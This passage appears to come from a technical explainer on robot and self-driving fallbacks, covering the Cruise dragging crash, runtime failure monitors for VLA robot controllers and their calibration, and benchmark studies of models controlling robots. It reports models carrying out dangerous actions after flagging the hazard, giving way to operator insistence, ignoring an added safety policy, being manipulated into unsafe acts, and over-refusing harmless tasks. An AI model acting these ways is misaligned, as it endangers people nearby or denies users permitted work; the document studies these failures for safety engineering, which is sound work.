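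United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a car with a driver should get there. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions. When such a system can't continue, it has to ask the driver to take over:

1. The car shows a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on its own displays.
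2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more intense and includes vibration.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins to stop by itself, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the first warning.
4. It turns on its hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stops in the least risky place it can reach.
5. It then stays where it is until someone operates the controls.

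The car keeps driving during the warning, so a slow driver doesn't cause a crash. Ten seconds is more than most people needed in the takeover experiments, and the car would have begun to stop by itself for the slowest participants.

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 while braking, so it stops more than half a kilometre after the first warning. For events known in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must begin the warning early enough to stop before it gets there. If a crash is imminent, for example because a ladder has fallen onto the road, the system must brake or swerve immediately, without waiting for the driver.

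The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver before anything goes wrong. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and starts the takeover request at most 15 seconds later.

Stopping is less safe if the car can't leave its lane, because a driver behind may not expect a stationary car on a motorway. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the stop. But after a severe failure, the car can begin stopping at once and may no longer be able to change lanes.

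The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The United States is not one of them. The rules assume that somebody is in the driver's seat, but an empty robotaxi has no driver to take over or to decide when it is safe to move again.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, waited at a red light in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green and both cars accelerated. A woman then stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

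Cruise (2024) later published the investigation it had commissioned, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In the following timeline, time zero is when the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer, at 19 mph |
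| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to drive again |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | The car detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph |

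The robotaxi moved again because its software misjudged the collision. After a frontal impact with a person, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. But the software had lost track of the woman's position and classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were.

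The software still did not recognise her when it finally stopped the car. Her body had held the car back while one wheel spun, and the system stopped because it treated the difference between the wheels as a fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The remote staff had almost no chance to prevent the dragging because the car paused for only 0.05 seconds between stopping and driving off. By the time they had connected, it was probably within a second or so of starting to stop by itself. Waiting for their approval before moving would have extended the oversight window to as long as they needed. They could then have told the car to stay where it was, because they had seen or heard enough to understand that it had hit someone. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that this wait, or a safety driver in the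 car, could have avoided the dragging entirely. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that it had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so it would have had to react to her landing instantly. But the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. Exponent suggests in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. The software had predicted that the paths of the woman and the Nissan would cross, but it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route.

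A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and this driver would have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to brake. Koopman objects that the analysis switches standards, comparing the car with a human when a human would have been too slow and excusing it as an immature robot when a human would have done better.

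Koopman also speculates that Cruise may have designed the car to move so quickly because the company was under heavy criticism for robotaxis that repeatedly stalled in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A car that always pulls over blocks fewer roads. Whatever Cruise's reasons, the designers had to choose between obstructing traffic and moving a car that might have someone underneath it.

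A bystander called an ambulance, and nobody at Cruise appears to have done so. The emergency crew had to use the car's intercom to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Cruise's incident team at first classified the crash as minor. According to Fortune (2024), more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but in early contacts with some regulators the company said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise played or tried to play a full video in its meetings that day without pointing out the dragging, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

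The woman survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which led the investigation, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and a month later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

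### When standing still is dangerous

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but other robots can injure someone by staying still or switching off. If a robot arm traps a worker's hand against a table and its brakes then lock, the hand stays trapped. The arm needs to back away instead, or go slack enough for the worker to push it off. ISO/TS 15066, as reproduced by Certifico, calls this kind of trapping quasi-static contact, as distinct from a knock from which the person can recoil.

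A humanoid needs power to stay upright. If one 1.7 metres tall loses power while leaning 5 degrees and falls like a stiff pole, it hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds. Its head lands at about 7 metres per second, given by √(3*gL*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is the robot's height. A real robot would fall differently because its knees and hips would bend, but it could still land on anyone within 1.7 metres, so the 1.1 metres from the separation formula would not be enough.

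An emergency stop for a humanoid should therefore usually let it crouch or sit before cutting the power. To do either safely, the robot needs its motors, balance sensors and some of its software for another second or two. The stop then loses one of its main advantages, that it works even if the software doesn't, so engineers have to verify those parts as carefully as the stop button.

A robot that is already falling can still control how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system for the Unitree G1 humanoid that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and then takes over from the walking controller. The system learned to land on sturdy parts of the body and shield the head and hands. Peak contact forces were about two thirds lower than in unprotected falls. This lowers the owner's repair costs but doesn't make falls safe for bystanders. A robot that rolls to one side to protect its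 head could roll onto a child, so a method meant to protect people would also have to account for where they are.

### The humanoid standard

No published ISO safety standard covers balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for one, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply to industry.

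The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on and which can still change substantially. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, describes a three-year schedule that starts in July 2025 and would end in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates an end date of 2027. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

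The draft applies to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A second part, on fitting such robots into a particular application, will follow. The draft covers only workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it won't apply to a humanoid that clears tables in someone's home, even though the people there are less likely to have had training and more likely to include small children.

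### Drones have to come down somewhere

A drone can hover while it waits for an answer, but only until its battery runs low. Suppose a drone flies at 60 metres, descends at 3 metres per second, travels at 10 metres per second and keeps two minutes of battery in reserve. The descent takes 20 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds to reach a landing place. The operator therefore has to find suitable places before the flight, so that one is always within a kilometre of flying, or less in a headwind.

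If a motor fails, the drone may have to land almost directly below. Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea showed in 2014 that a quadcopter can stay under control after losing a propeller if its software lets it spin around an axis. A parachute also works without motors, but it needs some height to open and then drifts with the wind. Both methods leave much less control over where the drone lands, so the operator also has to avoid routes over crowds.

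### Choosing a fallback without knowing everything

No single response is always safe, so designers prepare several and let the robot use the best one still available. Exponent's analysis includes the scale Cruise used to rate faults in its cars.

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A safety system, but the car can compensate | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then goes for repair |
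| 3 | Enough to put normal driving at risk | Pulls over and parks |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers out of places such as junctions |
| 5 | All of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Each step down the scale needs less from the car. Pulling over requires working sensors, steering and a map, while stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. Other robots can use similar scales. A robot arm can slow down, hold its position, or back out along the path it took. A humanoid can stand still, then sit. A drone can hover, fly to a prepared site, or land where it is.

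Cruise's scale ranks faults by how well the car can still drive. On 2 October the car had no detected fault before the crash and could drive perfectly well, but it had lost track of where the woman was. A fallback therefore also needs a list of information that the robot must have before using it, and the robot should treat any missing item as a reason not to use it. Koopman recommends that before moving after a crash, a car should have located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath. The Cruise car could have applied this condition without working out that the woman was underneath, as long as it registered that a person had been in front of it and that it could no longer account for her.

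Designers can set the threshold by comparing the harm of moving with the harm of waiting. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under or against the car, *H* the harm if it moves in that case, and *W* the harm done by blocking the road until somebody answers. Moving is better only if

*p* < *W*/*H*

Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for one minute, and that an answer takes five minutes. The car should then move only if *p* is below 1 in 2,000. If the car has just hit something it classified as a person, *p* is far above that. If a fire engine is stuck behind it and each minute of delay is 100 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 1 in 20, but the car should still stay. If the car has touched nothing and stopped only because it cannot interpret a junction, *p* is close to zero, so it should clear the way almost immediately if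 it can detect a safe path.

The calculation also shows why a car needs a plan for when no one answers. Waiting does more harm with every minute, as it did when robotaxis held up firefighters in the San Francisco blackout. A car stopped by a confusing signal could wait for a minute or two, then creep to the nearest kerb if its sensors show that the way is clear. But a car that has hit a person should stay put, however long it takes, until someone at the scene has looked underneath.

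## Detecting that a learned controller is failing

A fallback protects people only if something triggers it. A safety filter acts when the robot approaches a limit, but a VLA model can fail while staying within the limits, for example by pouring from the wrong bottle. To catch such failures, engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot while it works and raises an alarm when its behaviour looks unsafe or abnormal.

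A VLA model gives no error message when it fails. It outputs a motion command for any image and instruction, and the commands for mistaken and correct movements have the same format. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLA models on 87 instructions outside the standard tasks, made by combining verbs and objects from a simulated kitchen. None of the models completed any of the 24 feasible instructions, although all four could do the ten standard tasks. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA instead carried out or attempted a task from its training. In 13 runs it created a hazard that nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a stove on. A more broadly trained model might follow more of these instructions, but it could still fail without an error message.

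Many VLA models output a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, from a single observation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActFovea* that chunks save computation and make the motion smoother. Chunk length varies a lot between models. In Darwish and colleagues' experiments, OpenVLA output a new movement every 0.1 seconds. Its variant OpenVLA-OFT planned and carried out 0.8 seconds of movement at a time, while π0.5 planned five seconds ahead and carried out the first second.

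If a hand enters the scene just after π0.5 has received an image, nothing the camera records in the next second changes the arm's movement. If the hand appears at a random moment, the average wait until the model receives a new image is half a second. Action chunks also delay any monitor that relies on the model's internal signals, because the model produces new signals only when it runs.

Making the robot replan sooner helps with some failures but makes others worse. When Yu and colleagues added a gradual drift to a simulated robot's planned movements, replanning sooner raised its success rate from 83.1% to 89.9%. But a robot that replans more often also acts on bad images more often, and success fell from 76.2% to 70.7% when the camera images arrived late and from 49.3% to 32.4% when a pattern covered part of the view.

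### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest kind of failure detector checks whether the robot's observations are unfamiliar. In one version, a small neural network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on images from successful runs. Its error grows on images unlike those it trained on, so the error serves as the alarm score. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines this score with a measure of how uncertain the robot's controller is about its next movements.

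*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested both halves on π0.5 in simulation. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The observation half scored 0.874 on tasks in its training data but 0.661 on new ones. The uncertainty half did better on new tasks, scoring 0.843, and scored 0.793 across all tasks.

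Unfamiliar observations are a poor sign of failure because many, such as a new tablecloth, are harmless. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors whether the robot's state and the movement of the objects remain consistent with the task, which should make it less sensitive to the background. Familiar images can also be misleading, since a frozen camera keeps sending an image that looks normal. Yu and colleagues detect this by comparing movement in the image with the movement of the robot's joints.

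Another kind of monitor compares successive plans. When π0.5 plans 50 movements and carries out ten, the remaining 40 overlap with its next plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats large disagreements between overlapping plans as a sign of erratic behaviour. Estimating the disagreement well usually requires sampling several plans at each step, which takes extra computation. The method can also miss a robot reaching for the wrong cup, because its successive plans may all agree.

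The evidence on this method conflicts. Darwish and colleagues found that it detected 82% to 93% of failures in the three models they could test it on, but in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation its AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The failures in the first study came from reworded instructions, which may have made the models waver between objects. If so, the method's value depends on how a robot tends to fail, and engineers can't assume a good result on one set of tasks will carry over to another.

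The third kind of monitor uses signals inside the network. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector trained on a VLA model's internal features from both successful and failed runs. The detector outputs a single number for the likelihood of failure. The researchers found that these features contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks. They tested the detector on three VLA models, in simulation and on real robots.

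Progress Probes need no failed runs for training. Bhardwaj and colleagues label each moment of a successful run with the fraction of the run that remains, 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the time so far and *T* is the length of the run. They then fit a simple linear formula that estimates this fraction from the model's internal signals. While the robot works, the alarm score is

*s* = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

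where *μ* is the average length of a successful run. Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 12 seconds, 40% of the task should remain. If the probe estimates 70%, the robot is well behind schedule and the score is 0.3.

This score can't rise much at the start. A robot that has made no progress after a quarter of the usual time is only 25% behind, so an alarm threshold above 0.25 prevents almost all alarms before then. A robot that makes a mistake quickly may also appear to be on schedule.

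The OGAM monitor uses the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image most influence the next movement. It calculates how much attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper and everything else. It then compares this pattern with one from a successful run, stretching or compressing time so that slow movement alone doesn't count as failure. In most of the failures it misses, the model attends to the right object but the gripper fails to grasp it.

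The fourth kind is a second model that watches video of the robot and judges whether the robot is making progress. Such a model could in principle recognise that the robot is putting a knife in the toddler's bowl, which measuring the distance from the average run can't reveal. But it is slow. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, Robometer, a video model with four billion parameters, took 550 milliseconds per judgement, while a progress probe took 0.026 milliseconds. Video models also tend to detect a failure only once it has fully happened, according to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026).

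### Setting the alarm

Each monitor produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to stop the robot. A common method is conformal calibration. Engineers collect *n* successful runs that the monitor has not trained on, record the highest score in each run, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. They then set the alarm threshold at the

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest

score, where *α* is the false alarm rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.

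With 99 runs and *α* = 0.05, this gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score and four of the runs lie above it. If the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The top five places trigger a false alarm, so the probability of one is 5%. The method needs at least 19 runs for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target, because with fewer runs the formula gives a rank greater than *n*.

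The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. For any particular set, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

Calibration uses only successful runs, so it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 5% false-alarm target but catch only about 5% of failures. Engineers can learn the detection rate only by testing the monitor on runs that fail.

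The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change. If a family moves the robot to a brighter kitchen, successful runs there may score higher than any in the calibration set, and the robot may stop constantly. A change could also lower the scores of failed runs, and the monitor would then miss more of them without any visible sign. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only approximately for new tasks. Darwish and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for OGAM even under unchanged conditions, because they use the same successful runs to define normal behaviour and to set the threshold. When they used separate runs for the two steps, the average detection rate for one of the four models fell from 87% to 76%.

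Even a false alarm rate of 5% may be too high in practice because, as with Patriot's alarms, the share of alarms that are false grows as real failures become rarer. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and fails at 2% of them, and its monitor catches 87% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of the successful tasks. The monitor raises about 17 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so roughly three quarters of its alarms are false. In Darwish and colleagues' test of OpenVLA, 58 of 61 alarms were correct, but only because the model failed in about half of the runs.

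### What the experiments found

The table lists the main tests for which the researchers give detection rates.

| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, as tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues | 6 simulated tasks | 72% | 5% | On average 53% of the way through the run |
| Progress Probes | Same 6 tasks | 64% | 5% | On average 60% of the way through the run |
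| OGAM | 10 simulated kitchen tasks, four VLA models | 87–100% | 3–5% | Median of 5 to 12 s in a 20 s run |
| ActFovea | 40 simulated tasks with frozen cameras | 100% | Not given | Not given in seconds |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different tasks and different failures. The *SAFE* figures are for the version that takes earlier moments of the run into account. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' test, *SAFE* did somewhat better than Progress Probes, but it had trained on 300 failed runs. Companies may not have that many failed runs to train on, and collecting them on real robots can be expensive or dangerous.

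Progress Probes detected none of the failures in the first quarter of a run, 19% of them by the halfway point and 54% by three quarters. Even *SAFE* had detected only 37% by the halfway point. An operator who relied on either monitor would often learn of a failure when most of the run was over.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested their probes on a real Franka arm, with 20 runs for each of six tasks, half of them failures. The AUROC for separating individual moments of failure from normal ones was 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. They suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to affect the model's internal signals. But when they trained the probe without the coffee-bean task, the AUROC on that task rose to 0.84. Such a large change suggests that results from 20 runs per task are not very stable.

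OGAM's results come from 130 reworded instructions for each of four models, such as a different name for an object.

| Model | Failures detected | False stops | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

OGAM caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but a monitor that caught only 76% of failures in the long run would do the same about one time in twenty. The 5.0-second stopping time is the earliest that OGAM's rule allows, since it ignores the first two seconds and then waits for three seconds of continuous deviation. Darwish and colleagues calculated the stopping times from recordings, so the monitor has not yet stopped a moving robot.

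ActFovea is meant to handle specific disturbances, and Yu and colleagues tested it on 2,000 runs in which the camera images froze. It brought the robot to a controlled stop in every run, after an average of two further movements once it had detected the problem, compared with 259 without the stopping procedure. ActFovea also didn't lower the success rate when nothing was wrong, so it can't have stopped many runs that would have succeeded. These are excellent results for a fault that the designers had anticipated, but the tests don't show how ActFovea would handle an unanticipated fault.

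Park and colleagues' Hide-and-Seek tries to correct a weakness in *SAFE*, which labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot grasped a carrot perfectly before dropping it. Hide-and-Seek requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful run. A second training rule makes scores after the sharpest rise higher on average than those before it. The monitor therefore learns roughly when failures begin without anyone marking that moment in the training data.

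On a real xArm 6 arm controlled by π0.5, its balanced accuracy on new tasks was 91.4% with cubes and 97.2% with kitchen objects, compared with 79.7% and 87.8% for the better version of *SAFE*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. But these figures are averages over thresholds that aim for false alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. At a 20% rate, the robot would stop needlessly in one in five successful runs, which a warehouse could hardly accept.

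Hide-and-Seek's alarms seem better timed than those of the other monitors. In simulation, when it caught a failure, its alarm came before the failure began, by an average of 2% to 8% of the run. The better version of *SAFE* was late in three of four settings. In the worst setting, it was late by 27% of the run, which would be more than five seconds in a 20-second run. Park and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-5.2, to mark when each failure began, and human reviewers agreed with it 91% of the time.

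Some of those early alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers count any alarm during a failed run as a detection, even if it comes before anything has gone wrong. With a false alarm rate of 20%, a monitor that raised alarms at random would still "detect" about a fifth of failures, often early. Hide-and-Seek's high balanced accuracy shows that it does much better than this, but its average warning time is probably somewhat overstated.

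### Alarm time and time to harm

Li and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues' monitor produces a signal in under 100 milliseconds. This figure and OGAM's 5 to 12 seconds measure different things. OGAM's time runs from the start of the task, so it includes the period before anything went wrong. The 100 milliseconds is how long the monitor takes to produce a signal, which can happen long before the signal is strong enough to trigger an alarm. A progress probe needs only 0.026 milliseconds to calculate its score, yet it detected most failures in the second half of the run. A faster processor would hardly help monitors like this, because the evidence of failure takes seconds to build up.

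The table shows how far an arm travels during several kinds of delay, even if the failure is obvious from the first moment.

| Source of delay | Delay | Distance at 0.25 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from Zhou and colleagues' monitor | 0.1 s | 2.5 cm | 10 cm |
| One judgement by Robometer | 0.55 s | 14 cm | 55 cm |
| One judgement by the video model Park and colleagues tested | 2.3 s | 59 cm | 2.3 m |
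| OGAM's required period of deviation | 3 s | 75 cm | 3 m |

In the robot-arm example, the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second towards a hand 30 cm away, so it makes contact after 1.2 seconds. Zhou and colleagues' monitor and Robometer could both produce a signal in time, but OGAM could raise an alarm only after the arm had hit the hand. At 1 metre per second, only the fastest of the four would leave any distance for braking.

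Slower monitors are still useful for some of the hazards that OpenVLA created in the simulated kitchen. A stove left on may take minutes to start a fire, so an alarm after 12 seconds comes early enough. But a wine bottle knocked off a 90 cm counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so an alarm at the moment it tips over leaves no time to catch it. Preventing the fall would require the monitor to recognise the bad grasp beforehand, or the robot to move slowly near anything that can fall.

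A monitor of this kind can detect that a robot is doing the wrong task in time to stop it. But it needs several seconds of evidence, which is too slow for sudden contact with a person, so it can't replace a safety filter or a protective stop.

### Pairing a fast alarm with a slower model

Designers can combine a fast but crude monitor with a slow model that analyzes more of the scene. Li and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a fast loop enforces physical limits about 100 times a second and a slow loop interprets the robot's behavior about once a second. Agia's system, Sentinel, divides the work by type of failure. It compares successive plans to detect erratic movement and uses a video model to detect when the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress.

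*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) addresses what a robot should do while it waits for a slow language model to assess an alarm. A fast classifier compares the current observation with the robot's earlier experience. If the observation is unusual, the language model decides whether the robot needs a fallback and which one. Meanwhile, the motion planner permits only movements that keep all the prepared fallbacks possible for as long as the language model's answer may take. A drone with two landing sites, for example, would not fly so far towards one that it could no longer reach the other.

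The stopping formula for the remotely supervised car also gives the clear distance a robot needs if it keeps moving while it waits for the slow model's answer. The delays of the alarm and the slow model replace those of the person and the network. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 m/s², the alarm takes 0.1 seconds, and the slow model takes 2.3 seconds. The robot then needs about 2.65 metres of clear floor. With only 1 metre, it can wait for the answer and still stop in time only if it is moving at less than 0.4 metres per second. At full speed, it would have to start braking before the answer arrives. The calculation should use the slowest answer the designers allow for, and the robot should carry out a default fallback if that time runs out. As with a verified backup controller, someone has to make sure in advance that a safe manoeuvre exists wherever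 the robot goes.

The slow model can also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the fast monitor raised 17 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If a slow model dismissed 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones (both invented rates), about 10 false alarms and 16 correct ones would remain, so most alarms would be correct. But the share of failures detected would fall from 87% to about 78%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed failures could cause. A robot that folds towels could let the slow model cancel an alarm. A robot that carries boiling water should probably stop first and use the slow model only to decide whether to resume.

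The slow model can't catch what the fast monitor misses, because it only examines scenes that triggered an alarm. Running it about once a second, whether or not there is an alarm, would catch some of these cases, but only those in which harm takes several seconds to develop. The slow model can also be wrong, as the remote agent in Austin was about the school bus. If it can choose only from manoeuvres that engineers have already checked, a wrong answer can't produce an entirely new and dangerous movement.

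### A failed task is not the same as an injury

The results for OGAM and ActFovea come entirely from simulation. *SAFE*, Progress Probes and Hide-and-Seek were also tested on real arms, but those tests were small. Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated 120 runs. Park and colleagues collected 320 runs with cubes, a carrot, a toy duck and some dishes, and used part of that data for training. Simulated cameras don't get dirty, and simulated objects rarely slip or bend quite as real ones do, so detection rates in a busy kitchen could be considerably lower.

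A larger problem is that the 2026 experiments measure whether the robot completed its task, and most failures hurt nobody. In OpenVLA's 87 runs with unusual instructions, the robot followed none of the instructions but created a hazard in only 13. A monitor that caught 87% of all failures might have caught nearly all of those 13 or hardly any.

A robot can also injure someone while completing its task, for example by brushing a knife past a person's arm before putting it in the bowl. This run would count as a success in the experiments. If engineers used it for calibration, the monitor would treat the dangerous movement as normal, and the threshold could rise enough for the monitor to miss the next one. Engineers should remove such runs, including near misses, from the calibration data. To identify them, they need to record how close the robot came to people and how hard it touched things.

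The same recordings would make a more relevant test possible. Researchers could place an instrumented dummy hand in the workspace, let the controller fail in its usual ways, and measure the time from the alarm to contact. They would count an alarm as a success only if it came early enough for the robot to stop.

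## Limits and approvals set before the robot moves

Even with a good alarm, a moving robot has some time to do harm. If nobody can judge an action in that time, people have to set limits beforehand on where and when the robot may move, how fast, and with how much force. Commanders set similar limits when they restrict a weapon to one area for a few hours.

Designers then have to identify the dangerous situations beforehand. A list of everything a robot might meet would be endless, so in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins start with a rough description and add detail only where a safety analysis shows that it matters. Rain, for example, matters because it makes the ground slippery and blurs cameras, so a robot that measures its grip and checks its lenses doesn't need a weather forecast as well.

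An operating envelope is the set of situations in which the robot may act. In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth pair each state of a ship with each event that could happen in it, and decide whether the software, a person or both must deal with it. A person can be responsible for an event only if they can respond before the ship has to start a fallback. The paper's indicative response times are 10 seconds for someone supervising the ship and 10 minutes for someone who may be asleep. If a fishing boat could cross the ship's path with two minutes' notice, a sleeping operator can't be relied on to respond in time, so the ship needs an automatic response or a route that avoids fishing boats.

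### Why instructions to the model are not enough

The easiest ways to limit a robot are to write the limits into the model's instructions or to rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests. Early results were poor. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), the best of nine systems refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a test called ASIMOV-2.0, which includes stated limits such as not lifting more than 20 kg. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, report that every leading model in that test, including GPT-5, had a violation rate of at least 30%.

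Newer models still refuse dangerous requests less often when they control a robot than when they answer in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 19% when they moved a simulated robot's grippers using camera images. Identifying the objects for the models made no difference. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials with gripper control, and three refused in 41% of 252 trials with direct joint control. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. The main exception to this pattern was an instruction to stab a doll, which four of six models refused in most trials in *Inspect Robots* (2026).

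*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) covers harmless instructions that the scene makes dangerous to carry out. For example, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt tested six models on eleven such tasks, first as questions in a chat and later with a simulated arm. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless tasks that the models refused or left unfinished.

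| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe with the simulated arm | Harmless tasks not completed in robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% | 11–31% | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

In 73% of unsafe runs, the models had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then poured it because the operator had asked. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 robot-control runs but gave way in another 54 when the operator insisted. The two GPT models never gave way but also failed to complete many harmless tasks.

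Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In Sun and colleagues' tests, these models refused less often once they controlled a robot, while Alt found no decline in safety. One possible reason for the difference is that in SayDo the models could use named actions, such as "pour", and speak to the operator, while in most of Sun and colleagues' tests they had to steer the arms themselves. Such scores depend heavily on the set-up, so a hospital can't use them to predict how often its own robot would do something dangerous.

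In *LEASH* (2026), an added safety layer reduced GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation from 11.23% to zero. But Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore the layer's safety policy in some runs, and Grok 4.7 still had a harm rate of 38% on a real robot. Four other models caused no harm in 13 real runs each, though a robot that causes harm in one run out of five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing 13 runs without harm. Li and colleagues also document people manipulating language-controlled robots into unsafe acts, so hard limits should not depend on the model that chooses the robot's actions.

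### Limits outside the model

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's robot models combine reasoning about safety with lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. These lower-level systems can protect people from a model's mistakes only if they work without the model having to activate them.

The most reliable limit is physical separation. A fence with a locked gate keeps people away from a robot whatever its software does. It doesn't protect anyone who has to go inside, as at the Ajin factory, and it fails if workers bypass the switch on the gate to save time. A robot that shares a corridor with patients can't be fenced off.

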